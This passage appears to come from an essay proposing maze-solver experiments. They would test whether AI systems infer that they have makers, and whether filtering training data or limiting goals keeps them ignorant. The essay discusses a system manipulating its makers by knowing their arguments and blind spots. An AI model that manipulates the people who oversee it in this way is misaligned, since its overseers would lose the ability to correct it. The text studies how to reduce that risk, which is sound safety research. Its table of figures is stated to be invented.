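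A system's belief that someone made its tasks matters more if the system has goals beyond them, because it then has a reason to consider that the maker could stop, reward or change it. If its only goal is to finish the current proof, and it can produce only proofs, it can do little with that belief. Limiting a system's goals and available actions may therefore help more than hiding the existence of a maker, especially if the system might infer one anyway.

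To manipulate its makers skilfully, a system needs to know who they are, what they want, which arguments convince them and which mistakes they overlook. Filtering seems most likely to work on this knowledge because it is detailed. But a system also needs much of it to understand what people mean by an unclear request. The case for ignorance is therefore strongest for systems whose tasks people can specify exactly, such as proving theorems.

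### A test with matched tasks

Researchers could test the three positions on small systems that learn to solve mazes. People would draw half of the test mazes, each with some aim in mind. A program would generate the other half by an undirected process, such as removing walls at random. Someone would have to write the program, but nobody would choose where the openings in any particular maze went.

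The drawn and random mazes should match in size, difficulty and number of dead ends, or the system could tell them apart by those features. It would be better to take the random mazes as they come and discard the drawn ones that don't match. If researchers instead searched through thousands of random mazes for ones that looked like the drawn ones, they would be choosing the random mazes for a purpose.

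Asking the system whether someone made a maze would give it the idea, and a maze solver may not understand questions at all. Researchers could instead put an unfamiliar coloured tile beside one branch of each maze. In drawn mazes, the person who drew the maze places the tile to mark the way out, while in random mazes the tile goes beside a branch chosen at random. Following the tile counts as a hit in a drawn maze and a false alarm in a random one. The system gets no reward during the test, so it can't learn from the results.

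A system might follow the tile just because it is bright. To check for this, researchers could let the system watch some tiles drift into place at random. If it understands where those tiles came from, it should ignore them.

Following a tile shows at most that the system treats it as having a purpose. To test whether the system has the idea of a maker, researchers could have one person draw a series of mazes with tiles that point the wrong way, then add misleading arrows to later mazes. A system that thinks of the tiles as someone's work should distrust that person's arrows before any arrow has misled it, while a system that has only learned about tiles should not.

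### How a default and a discovery would differ

Suppose researchers test two systems on 100 drawn mazes and 100 random ones. They then show both systems a thousand other mazes of each kind, with feedback on which tiles were useful, and test them again. Finally, they repeat the test with very little computing time for each maze. The figures below are invented, and d′ measures how well a system tells the two kinds apart.

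| Stage | Default: hits | Default: false alarms | Default: d′ | Discovery: hits | Discovery: false alarms | Discovery: d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before comparing mazes | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | 10% | 10% | 0 |
| After comparing them | 85% | 40% | 1.3 | 85% | 10% | 2.3 |
| After comparing them, in a hurry | 80% | 60% | 0.6 | 50% | 10% | 1.3 |

At the start, the system with the default judges 120 of the 200 mazes correctly, and the other system judges 100 correctly. The first system's 60 false alarms show that it mostly assumes makers, so its higher accuracy doesn't show that it has learned more about them. After the comparison, the two systems have the same hit rate, and their false alarms again distinguish them. When hurried, the system with the default produces more false alarms again, whereas the system that discovered the difference between the mazes loses hits.

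Researchers could then train new versions of the system, leaving out one ingredient each time. If leaving out ingredients can't keep the system ignorant, false alarms should stay near 60% in every version. If it can, false alarms might fall to 55% without other agents in training and to 15% without made objects, which would suggest that made objects matter more.

With 100 random mazes, a measured rate of 60% is accurate to within about 10 percentage points. That is enough to tell 60% from 15% but not 15% from 10%. Researchers would also need to train several separate copies of each version, because one copy might have an unusual habit. Tice and colleagues couldn't do this because each of their models took about 20,000 hours of computing on an advanced chip, but maze solvers take much less computing to train.

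An experiment could test whether inferring the wrong purpose does harm. The people drawing the mazes would each work towards one of four aims, such as making the solver pass a certain square, and the system would then solve new mazes in which the best route depends on the aim. Random guessing would pick the right aim 25% of the time. If restricted systems did little better than that, but still changed their routes to suit their guesses and did worse than systems that made no guess, then telling them the aim would be safer than leaving them to guess it.
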